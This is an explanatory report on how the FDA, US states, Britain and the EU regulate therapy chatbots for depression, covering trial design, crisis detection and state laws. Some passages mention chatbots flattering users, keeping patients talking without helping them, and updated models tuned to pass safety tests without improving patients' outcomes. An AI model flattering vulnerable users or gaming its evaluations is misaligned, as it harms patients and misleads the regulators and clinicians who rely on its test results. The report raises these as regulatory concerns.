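The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis of major depression. Goodman said the idea "would make me very nervous". The committee would consider it only for mild depression. Members wanted evidence as strong as that for supervised use, a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis, and safeguards to keep other people from using the app. They also called for randomized trials run independently of the developer, and Dorsey wanted years of safety data on thousands of people. Omer Liran, who co-directs virtual medicine at a Los Angeles hospital, objected that the app would leave patients to seek help themselves in an emergency.

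A more autonomous version of the chatbot would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. For this version, the committee worried most about wrong diagnoses. The chatbot would have to rule out physical illnesses and other psychiatric disorders, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, and members didn't think current systems could do this reliably. They asked for close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proven methods of ruling out other conditions, extensive randomized trials and a way for the chatbot to stop when its assessment is uncertain.

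The agreement would have to be very close. Suppose 1,000 people download the app, 200 of whom have major depression, and its diagnosis is right for 90% of those with the disorder and 90% of those without it. It would treat 180 people who have major depression and 80 who don't, and miss 20 who do. Almost a third of its patients would be treated for a disorder they don't have, and a trial in people with confirmed depression would provide little evidence about them.

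The FDA's most ambitious adult version would diagnose and treat several conditions "related to sadness". The committee rated this the riskiest because each added condition gives the chatbot more ways to make a mistake. Members also feared that poorer patients would get chatbots while others got human care. They wanted several layers of assessment, years of research and validated biomarkers, which are measurable signs of illness, such as changes in a person's voice. Psychiatrists have no such biomarkers for diagnosing depression, so this requirement was stricter than the standard for doctors.

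### Users aged 21 or under

When FDA staff asked about prescribing the chatbot to children and adolescents, the 11 members were silent. The chair, cardiologist Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." Members mentioned developing brains, differences in maturity, difficult relationships with caregivers and the known harms of too much screen time. They also recognized that many young people can't get care.

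For prescription use, the committee asked for large controlled trials in young people, with child mental health specialists involved. It wanted clinicians to supervise continuously and receive data from the app. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, suggested that the app shut off after a set time. The committee was strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous version for young people.

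The FDA's age limit puts a 10-year-old and a 21-year-old student in the same category, although many participants in the Woebot, Tess and Kai trials were university students and hardly any trials have enrolled children. The FDA may be more flexible about the older end of the range, as it was with Motivista.

### Designing a sham conversation

The FDA usually expects a sham control in trials of digital treatments. Rejoyn's maker could create one by altering a memory exercise, but it is much harder to remove the therapy from a conversation, because being listened to may be part of the treatment. Pamela Scott, who oversees psychiatric devices at the FDA, asked the committee what a reasonable control would be, but McKay reports that it gave no firm answer. The psychiatrist John Torous suggested several comparisons, including a chatbot that talks about the weather and a mindfulness app. The main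 options would test different things:

| Comparison | What better results with the therapy chatbot would show | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | It is better than waiting | Everyone knows their group |
| Chatbot that discusses the weather | It is better than small talk | Participants may guess that it isn't therapy |
| Friendly chatbot without CBT | The CBT adds something | Friendly conversation may also help |
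| Mindfulness app | It is better than another cheap option | The two products look different |
| Medication or a human therapist | It is better than standard care | Costly, and everyone knows their group |

The friendly chatbot is probably the most informative sham, because it would show whether the therapeutic design matters, but it is also the hardest to outperform. ChatMind, for example, had no clear advantage over ordinary ChatGPT in its small trial.

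The control chatbot would also need to respond properly in a crisis, such as when a depressed participant says they want to die. Both groups would therefore need the same crisis safeguards, so comparing them couldn't show whether those safeguards prevent harm.

Keeping participants unaware of their group, known as blinding, is difficult even with a good sham. Many people know from using ChatGPT what a capable chatbot can do, and participants can ask the program what it is for. The FDA's briefing paper recommends testing the blinding procedures before the main trial, giving both groups comparable training and having an independent evaluator assess the result. Researchers could describe the study as a comparison of two chatbots and ask participants after a few days which one they think they have. Asking only at the end would be less useful, because people who feel better may guess they had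 the real treatment.

### Counting missed crises

A crisis that the software misses may leave no record, unlike an alarm. To find missed cases, researchers have to read conversations that the software didn't flag, or ask participants regularly about suicidal thoughts and check whether the chatbot detected them. They also have to decide whether suicidal thoughts that a participant never mentions to the chatbot count as a miss.

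Even then, a normal trial would contain few crises. Suppose 300 people use the chatbot and 5% of them, or 15 people, reveal a suicidal crisis. If the chatbot recognizes all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would require the chatbot to recognize about 300 crises in a row, which would take around 6,000 users. Excluding people with recent suicidal thoughts, as several trials did, makes crises in the trial even rarer.

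Researchers can test a chatbot on thousands of simulated patients in crisis without putting anyone at risk, and they know the right answer in advance. But simulated patients may write more clearly than real people, so a chatbot that does well with them could still miss a crisis that a real person mentions only in private code or a passing remark. Companies will probably need evidence from both simulated and real patients.

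### A model that changes after the trial

A company may test one model and sell another a year later. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA application. A predetermined change control plan lets the company describe future changes when it submits the device. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and changes that follow the plan don't need another application. According to the briefing paper, the agency would look at how specific the planned changes are, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the company will track performance and inform users. The plan should also state when the company must report that the device is not working as intended.

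Suppose the FDA authorizes the prescription chatbot with a plan that allows its maker to replace the language model with a newer version. The plan doesn't allow changes to the diagnosis, the age range or the course of therapy. Before each replacement, the company must run 1,000 new simulated conversations, 300 of which contain a crisis, and meet three targets. All the numbers here are invented:

| Test | Target | New model | New model after changes |
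|---|---|---|---|
| Crises missed, out of 300 | 6 or fewer | 12 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 700 | 35 or fewer | 21 | 30 |
| Replies that clinicians judge good CBT | At least 90% | 94% | 93% |

1. The new model gives good CBT replies but misses too many crises, so the company can't release it under the plan.
2. The company makes the crisis classifier more sensitive. This catches more crises but causes more false alarms.
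3. It repeats the test with fresh conversations, because a system adjusted to pass the old ones might do well only on those. The new version meets all three targets.
4. The company releases it to 5% of patients. Clinicians read a sample of conversations, and the company can switch back to the old model if problems appear.
5. When the wider release begins, the company updates the labeling, tells patients and prescribers what has changed, and keeps a record for the FDA.

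If the company later wants to treat anxiety disorders or sell the chatbot over the counter, it has to submit a new application, because the plan covers neither.

The plan would work only if the chatbot's maker controls when its model changes. Many chatbots run on another company's model, and that company might withdraw the old version before the new one passes. The chatbot's maker would need a contract that prevents this.

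A bigger weakness is that none of the three tests measures whether patients get better. The company can't run a new trial for every update, so the plan assumes that a model with similar test results will have a similar effect on depression. A new model could pass the tests and still flatter patients more than the old one did, or keep them talking longer without helping them. Monitoring symptoms after release might reveal a large drop in effectiveness, but without a comparison group it would probably miss a small one.

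### Disagreements at the meeting

Nicholas Jacobson, who helped create Therabot, warned the FDA against rules that tie each chatbot to one diagnosis or allow only prescription use. People with depression often have other disorders, and many already use unregulated general-purpose chatbots. The committee considered the version for several conditions the most dangerous, but that version also made its own diagnoses. The FDA could allow a chatbot to treat several conditions without letting it diagnose them. For example, a chatbot could treat depression and anxiety in people whose clinicians had diagnosed both, provided that trials had included such patients. This would address much of Jacobson's objection.

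Jacobson also thought developers should test their models continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted the FDA to require access for independent researchers, clinicians and patients to run their own simulated crises. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, doubted that an understaffed agency could evaluate products that change constantly. Outside access would help with her concern, since a developer has little reason to look hard for its own product's failures.

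Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials of standalone tools for serious disorders, and no autonomous therapy for minors until it has proved safe and effective in adults. He said companies should study, before authorization, how a model's behavior might change, because the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He also warned that companies could use authorization as a shield when patients sue. That risk is greater for devices with premarket approval. Since the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Riegel v. Medtronic, federal law has blocked many state-law claims over those devices, but it gives manufacturers of 510(k) devices much less protection.

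Requiring trials is reasonable for a product that claims to treat major depression, since doctors and patients would rely on that claim, although strict requirements could push some people toward untested chatbots. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the meeting that there was no high-quality evidence for generative AI as a mental health treatment (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*). The larger Kai and Mindsurf trials have come out since, but neither tested a chatbot as the only treatment for people with diagnosed major depression.

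Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued for leaving wellness chatbots such as Ash under existing FDA policy. Torous asked how the company separates wellness from medical use. Hull said that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose and that they need professional care alongside it. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed such warnings. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, said that reminders can't overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. He said regulators may have to limit what the machine can do.

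Hull and Abrams were mostly talking about different products, so the FDA could in principle agree with both. But doing so would give companies even more reason to use the wellness label. The psychologist Vaile Wright proposed a public list of products that are authorized or under enforcement discretion. The list would let patients check a product's status, though it wouldn't make an unlisted chatbot any safer.

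### FDA action since the meeting

The Government Accountability Office confirmed on November 20, 2026, that the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. In September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device, although it had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI.

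The FDA's main step since the meeting is a discussion paper on generative AI in all medical devices, released on August 18, 2026. It proposes rating risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other possible risk factors, including patients' difficulty in judging an answer, conversations that become more directive as they go on, and sending people to emergency care too rarely or too often. All of these could apply to a therapy chatbot for depression.

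The paper also suggests assessing software somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A company would test the chatbot's knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in a clinical setting. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who spoke at the November meeting, had suggested a similar model for chatbots. For the clinical step, a company could sometimes use "shadow deployment" instead of a prospective study, running the software alongside normal care without affecting it. This would suit a therapy chatbot less well than a program that reads scans, because a chatbot can't have a real conversation with patients without affecting them.

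The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, which is close to what Abrams had warned against. The paper proposes that when a device maker buys a model from another company, the model's developer could voluntarily submit confidential files to the FDA.

The ideas in the FDA's discussion paper are not binding. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that many people had expected draft guidance and that formal policy could take months or years. The discussion paper doesn't explain which generative products count as devices. *How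 should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments.

Guidance specific to mental health has moved more slowly. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as "under construction", a category that ranks below both of the agency's priority lists. When MedTech Dive asked whether the FDA was working on a policy for generative AI in mental health, the department didn't answer directly.

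The agency's plans for fiscal 2027, published on October 1, 2026, are more definite about AI in general. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities include drafting guidance on generative AI and finishing the January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. That draft covers what companies should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime, so it would apply to a therapy chatbot that is a medical device.

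A generative therapy product may reach patients under FDA oversight before any of these documents is final. Limbic is taking part in the FDA's TEMPO pilot with an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by phone. The pilot doesn't require prior authorization.

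## What do US states, consumer regulators and attorneys general require?

States have moved much faster than the FDA. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states this year. Some of the laws that passed regulate mental health care by reserving therapy for licensed people, restricting what a chatbot may claim to be, or setting conditions for offering one. Others regulate companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. These companion laws often apply to ChatGPT and similar products, which the therapy laws mostly don't cover.

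### Therapy only from licensed people

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the best-known therapy law, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. The ban mentions AI as one example of how a company might offer therapy, so a scripted program sold as therapy would probably violate it too.

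The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A CBT workbook clearly qualifies. OpenAI can argue that ordinary ChatGPT doesn't purport to offer therapy. Ash is a harder case, because its maker calls it a well-being app but trained it on therapy data, and the Act doesn't specify whether an interactive program can count as self-help "material". The Act has no exception for FDA-authorized devices, so authorization might not be enough to sell a therapy chatbot in Illinois.

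Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. If AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Professionals may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- talk with clients in any form of "therapeutic communication", which includes offering reassurance or empathy
- produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
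- detect emotions or mental states.

A psychologist in Chicago who gave a client who can't sleep a CBT chatbot to use between sessions would therefore probably break the law, even though the same client can use ChatGPT alone. The FDA's advisers, by contrast, were most comfortable with a chatbot that a clinician prescribes and monitors.

The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Legislators presumably meant to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on AI, but read literally, the definition would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which can't have been the intention.

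Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm, after a hearing. The Act doesn't define a single violation, so a company with 1,000 users in the state might owe up to $10,000 if the product counts as one violation, or up to $10 million if each user does. The Act doesn't give patients a right to sue.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) took effect on June 22, 2026, and uses much of the same vocabulary as the Illinois Act. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Rhode Island*, it bans the same offers to the public and restricts therapists in much the same way, but adds exceptions for research with patients' consent and for AI systems developed by federal agencies. Another new law in the state requires health care providers to notify patients when they use AI, according to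 Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

*An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) aims to protect people from psychological harm, including suicide, by preventing AI systems from delivering mental health services independently. The law bars companies from providing or advertising such services through AI alone, and took effect on passage in June, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules*. It also changes the state's rules on unprofessional conduct, so a therapist who misuses AI may face discipline. Lynn Currier, who leads the state's association of social workers, said the main aim was to stop independent therapy bots, whether they offer therapy "explicitly or implicitly" (VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026)).

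Maine's law appears to follow the Illinois model as well.

### Limits on what a chatbot may claim

Tennessee's narrower law bars companies from advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. A company could comply by changing its advertisements and how the chatbot describes itself, while keeping the same CBT conversations.

Nevada's 2025 law similarly bars a company from suggesting that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or from calling it a therapist, counselor or psychiatrist. It also bars companies from offering AI that they have specifically programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. This second rule makes the law closer to a ban for a product like Therabot, but it usually wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, which isn't programmed specifically for therapy. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

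Colorado's law on companion chatbots takes effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), written by three lawyers, reports that the law restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. On that description, Colorado's restriction on claims is closer to Tennessee's law than to Illinois's.

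These rules address false credentials, but they offer less protection to someone who knows that the chatbot is a program and trusts it anyway.

### Utah's conditions

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates how companies run them. Its 2025 law covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the company says the chatbot can help treat or manage a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe it can. Calling the product a wellness app doesn't by itself exempt it.

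A covered chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user first gets access, again when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell or share identifiable health information or what the user types, with limited exceptions, such as sending it to a health care provider with the user's consent. It also may not use what someone types to choose advertisements, so it can't show a user an advertisement for sleeping pills because they wrote that they can't sleep. It must label any advertisement that appears in the conversation. The maximum administrative fine is $2,500 per violation.

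Utah also gives a company accused of practicing therapy without a license a legal defense if it has written and followed a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state and involved licensed therapists in developing the chatbot. The law doesn't require a trial showing that the chatbot reduces symptoms, so an ineffective chatbot could meet these conditions.

### Why counts of "ban" states differ

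*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans. Tobey and colleagues list eight states with laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, whether or not those laws ban them.

| State | Ruder's list | Tobey's list | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont | Yes | Yes | Only licensed people may offer therapy |
| Maine | Yes | Yes | Apparently the same |
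| Nevada | Yes | Yes | No AI presented as, or programmed for, professional care |
| Tennessee | Yes | Yes | No AI presented as a mental health professional |
| Colorado | Yes | No | Chatbots may not claim to be licensed |
| Delaware | No | Yes | Limits on claims to provide professional care |
| Utah | No | Yes | Chatbots allowed under conditions |

Counted strictly, three or four of these states, or five with Nevada, reserve therapy for licensed people. People in those states can still legally ask a chatbot for help, because the laws apply to companies and clinicians, not users.

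### Companion chatbots

Tobey and colleagues compare companion chatbot laws in 12 states. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help.

Most of these state laws cover only chatbots that act like a person and keep up a relationship over time. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska more broadly cover programs that simulate human conversation, which probably includes ChatGPT. Connecticut also bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of offering mental health services, as almost any generative chatbot is. The ban has narrow exceptions.

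The crisis rules rarely specify how well detection must work. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a referral, and Hawaii requires them to measure such thoughts with evidence-based methods. None of the examples in the comparison sets a maximum rate of missed crises. In most states, a company that has a protocol and follows it could probably comply even if its detector misses many messages that only hint at a crisis.

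New York's first AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to have a crisis protocol and to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

California's first law, SB 243, has a similar basis. It requires safety protocols and a clear notice where people could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Users known to be minors get a reminder every three hours. Unlike New York, California lets people injured by a violation sue.

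In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, which requires companies to assess a companion chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The audit could address the weakness of the crisis protocols only if auditors test real conversations instead of just reading the company's policies.

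### New York's October 2026 law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 features that companies may not provide to users under 18. It covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts its replies, including general-purpose chatbots, but exempts systems limited to a narrow purpose such as customer service.

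Some of the banned features are plainly dangerous, such as promoting self-harm or discouraging a child from seeking help. A covered chatbot also may not do things that are common in ordinary chatbots, such as flatter a minor, offer personal opinions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them. New York is trying to ban sycophancy, which developers still can't reliably remove from their models.

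Two of the rules could make chatbots worse at handling a crisis. Suppose a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT on Monday that they can't sleep and feel useless, and on Wednesday asks how to find a new home for their dog. The chatbot isn't allowed to use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before, so it can't connect the two messages. It also isn't allowed to ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of danger between conversations, would apparently be illegal for this user.

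The memory rule would also prevent a normal course of CBT, because the chatbot couldn't ask on Wednesday about an exercise it set on Monday. The law has no exception for safety features, supervised treatment or FDA-authorized devices, although the attorney general may write rules to clarify it.

Adults are affected too, because a company may provide the listed features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. A user's own statement that they are an adult isn't enough. At least one method must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. New Yorkers who refuse an age check would get a chatbot without those features.

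The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. An earlier version would also have let private individuals sue for punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that this would discourage useful innovation. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

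Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that it leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her concern is justified, because "That sounds exhausting" could be a direct response to a tired teenager or an output suggesting that the chatbot feels sympathy.

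### The veto of California's SB 903

California nearly joined the states with laws on AI therapy. SB 903, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have barred companies from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would also have required consent before AI recorded a session, restricted the use of AI in screening patients, and divided responsibility for AI between therapists and their employers.

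The Assembly passed the final version by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0. Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature hasn't overridden one in more than 40 years. LegiScan's record doesn't include Newsom's reasons.

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsday quotes him as saying that the bill's broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. That argument hardly applies to SB 903, which mainly concerned the advertising and practice of therapy.

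The sponsors of SB 903 included the state's associations of psychologists and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill would have protected both professions. The board, which licenses therapists, wanted changes before it would fully support the bill.

California already bars AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a health care license. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) says concerns about chatbots claiming to be doctors and psychologists remained despite recent legislation. After the veto, a company in California can still offer an emotional support chatbot if it doesn't invent credentials and follows the companion laws.

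### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators have relied more on older consumer protection laws than on the new therapy laws. Neither Illinois nor Nevada appears to have announced a fine for an AI therapy product. The new laws may still have an effect, since companies may change their products or leave the state to avoid a fine.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and use what people tell their chatbots. Such orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. No FTC penalty against a therapeutic chatbot seems to have followed.

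The FTC's 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online service with human therapists, suggests what penalty a chatbot company might face. BetterHelp had promised to keep health information private but shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. It agreed to pay $7.8 million and stop the practice. The same rules would apply to a chatbot company that broke a similar promise, or that advertised without adequate evidence that its product reduces depression.

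Pennsylvania has sued over chatbots that posed as licensed clinicians. States could bring such cases before they had AI laws, because practicing a licensed profession without a license was already illegal. A false claim of licensure is also easier to prove than psychological harm, since the state can check its own register. It is harder to determine whether the company is responsible when a user created the character or the model generated the false credential.

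Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. If the states win, the case could affect far more people than the Illinois Act, because it concerns the chatbot that most people use.

### Federal efforts to block state laws

In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Levy reports that Congress was doing little to regulate AI in late October 2026.

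The companion laws for minors are relatively safe, because the order says the proposed federal law should leave state child safety protections in place. Therapy laws for adults have no such exception, but states have licensed health professionals for more than a century, and a federal law would need broad wording to override that power. Rules that restrict what a chatbot can say to an adult may be the most open to challenge.

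Companies may also challenge New York's bans on opinions and flattery as unconstitutional restrictions on speech. Character Technologies made a similar free-speech argument about its chatbots' output in the Garcia case.

### Do the bans protect people?

The argument for reserving therapy for licensed people is about accountability. A licensed therapist has trained under supervision, must keep clients' information confidential and can lose the license after harming someone. A chatbot has no license, and its maker may disclaim responsibility in the terms of use. Even if trials show that a chatbot reduces symptoms on average, a user it harms may still have nobody to hold responsible.

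Licensing also protects the income of current license holders. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes an announced aim of "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers. That aim does not appear in the Act's purpose clause. Therapists can be right about the risks even though they benefit from the ban, but legislators should want evidence from people with less at stake.

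Opponents say that bans take help away from people who can't get a therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Padilla cited the shortage to explain why people turn to unsafe chatbots, but it supports the opponents' argument equally well, because a ban doesn't increase the number of therapists. TechNet, an industry group, opposed AB 1064 on similar grounds, warning that students could lose access to crisis support. The trials support the access argument mainly for adults with mild or moderate symptoms.

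The strongest objection to the Illinois approach is that it restricts purpose-built chatbots most, because they look most like therapy to a regulator, even though some have trial evidence or staff who respond to emergencies. After the Illinois Act passed, Slingshot AI blocked its chatbot Ash in the state and urged people who tried to use it to contact their legislators. Some of them may have found a therapist, while others probably went to ChatGPT, which remained available.

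A ban could still help if it stopped companies from selling untested products as therapy, and it would have fewer unwanted effects if it exempted FDA-authorized devices and chatbots that a clinician supervises. Utah's approach would cover more products without banning therapy chatbots, though its conditions would need to include a real test of how the chatbots handle crises. For the general-purpose chatbots that most people use, the companion laws and consumer protection suits are more relevant than any of the therapy laws.

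No published study seems to have measured whether any of these laws changed chatbot use, symptoms or harm, and existing surveys are too small to show it. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so a national survey of 1,009 young people, such as the one by McBain and colleagues, would include about 40 from the state. If 19% of them had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, the margin of error would be about ±12 percentage points. Researchers would need to survey a few thousand people in Illinois and in a similar state without a ban, before and after the law, and ask which chatbot they used. No one is known to have collected baseline data before Illinois passed its law, but researchers could still do so before the nine companion laws start in 2027.

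## How do Britain, the European Union and other countries regulate them?

Britain and the European Union (EU) also regulate therapeutic chatbots mainly through medical device law, but companies there find it harder to avoid that law by calling a chatbot a wellness product. In January 2026, Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from Britain over device rules, though it still offered the app in most of the United States. A therapy chatbot can enter Britain's lowest risk class without outside review, while EU law almost always requires such a review.

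### Britain's two tests

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last revised in July 2026, classes software as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose and does more with a user's information than a digital book would.

Software has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as treatment or monitoring, for a clinical condition or its symptoms, even if the company doesn't name a disorder. An app for "low mood" qualifies if its presentation implies that people with diagnosable symptoms could use it. The MHRA may infer this from advertisements, from use in the NHS, or from the app giving users the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and letting them continue whatever they score.

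The guidance describes an app whose website mentions only well-being, although family doctors regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. Its maker must treat it as a medical device or remove the medical claims and make sure clinicians stop recommending it. The British wellness category is narrower than the American one. The FDA lets a company claim that healthy habits may help people live well with anxiety, but the MHRA classes an app that "reduces stress for those with epilepsy" as medical because its users have a diagnosis.

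The other test is what the software does. Storing a diary entry or showing fixed lessons counts as "low functionality", so an app that does only these things isn't a device, even if it is for depression. Personalized replies and any use of AI count as "high functionality", and the guidance lists an "AI coach / companion / therapist" as an example.

An app that asks three basic questions and suggests a sleep lesson to people who report sleeping badly can still count as low functionality, but only if its maker shows in user studies that typical users can spot and check a wrong result. A scripted chatbot that runs "I can't sleep and I feel useless" through a classifier would probably fail this test, because users can't see how it sorted their message.

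A company could therefore sell a digital CBT workbook with fixed pages, like the one that matched Limbic Care, without device regulation, while a chatbot with the same exercises would be a device. The distinction makes sense as a rule about risk, since fixed pages can't give a suicidal reader unexpected advice, but it doesn't reflect which product works better.

### A light class for treatment

In Britain, makers of Class I devices certify their own products and register them with the MHRA. An outside organization called an approved body must review devices in Class IIa and above. Current rules put most therapy software in Class I by default, but software that diagnoses a disorder, or provides decisive information for a diagnosis, is in Class IIa.

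Oddly, a chatbot that treats depression for 12 weeks can be in Class I, while one that only estimates which disorder a person has before they see a therapist is in Class IIa. This may change, because the government is still writing the classification rules for a new framework.

Britain's Class I is also less useful than it looks, because many app stores don't separate Northern Ireland, where EU device rules apply, from the rest of the United Kingdom. The MHRA says a device sold through those stores must meet both British and EU rules, and the EU rules would put nearly any therapy chatbot in Class IIa or higher.

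### Limbic Access and NICE

Limbic Access, a Class IIa chatbot from the company behind Limbic Care, takes referrals for NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, but doesn't provide therapy. It collects contact details and symptoms, gives the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and writes a report for the clinician with risk levels and possible diagnoses. The company's announcement of the chatbot's certification, *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world* (Carrington, 2023), claims 93% accuracy in predicting disorders.

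Certification allows a company to sell a device, but doesn't show that the NHS should buy it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on that. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) recommends using Limbic Access and a similar assistant from Wysa for three years while the companies collect more evidence. The companies must confirm each year that the research is on track, and NICE can withdraw its recommendation if it isn't. Clinics pay for the chatbots from normal NHS funds, but the companies have to find the money for the research.

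NICE found only limited evidence that the assistants save time or improve assessments. It judged the risk low, and patients still have a full assessment with a clinician. NICE left Limbic's suggested diagnoses out of its review, so its recommendation doesn't support the 93% figure. About 40% of Talking Therapies services already used Limbic Access, at £4.20 to £6.59 per referral. NICE thought saving even a few minutes per assessment could justify the cost.

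NICE has been stricter about treatment. Its *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* (2023) allows the NHS to use two online CBT programs, Deprexis and Space from Depression, while their makers gather evidence, but only with support from a therapist or trained practitioner. NICE found limited evidence for Wysa's app for treating depression and still restricts it to research studies, though NHS services can use another Wysa chatbot to take depressed patients' details.

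NICE wants evidence on depression programs to include how many people get worse, relapse or stop treatment, which many chatbot trials didn't report. Unlike the FDA's TEMPO pilot, NICE requires regulatory approval before patients use a product.

### Ash's withdrawal

Ash entered the British market in July 2025, and the news site STAT confirmed its withdrawal six months later. Aguilar (2026) reports in the STAT newsletter *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that Slingshot AI told British users the app would no longer be available because of concerns that it broke regulations. The Society for Digital Mental Health blames the withdrawal on unclear rules and says there was no safety failure. It quotes Slingshot AI's chief executive telling users, "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours".

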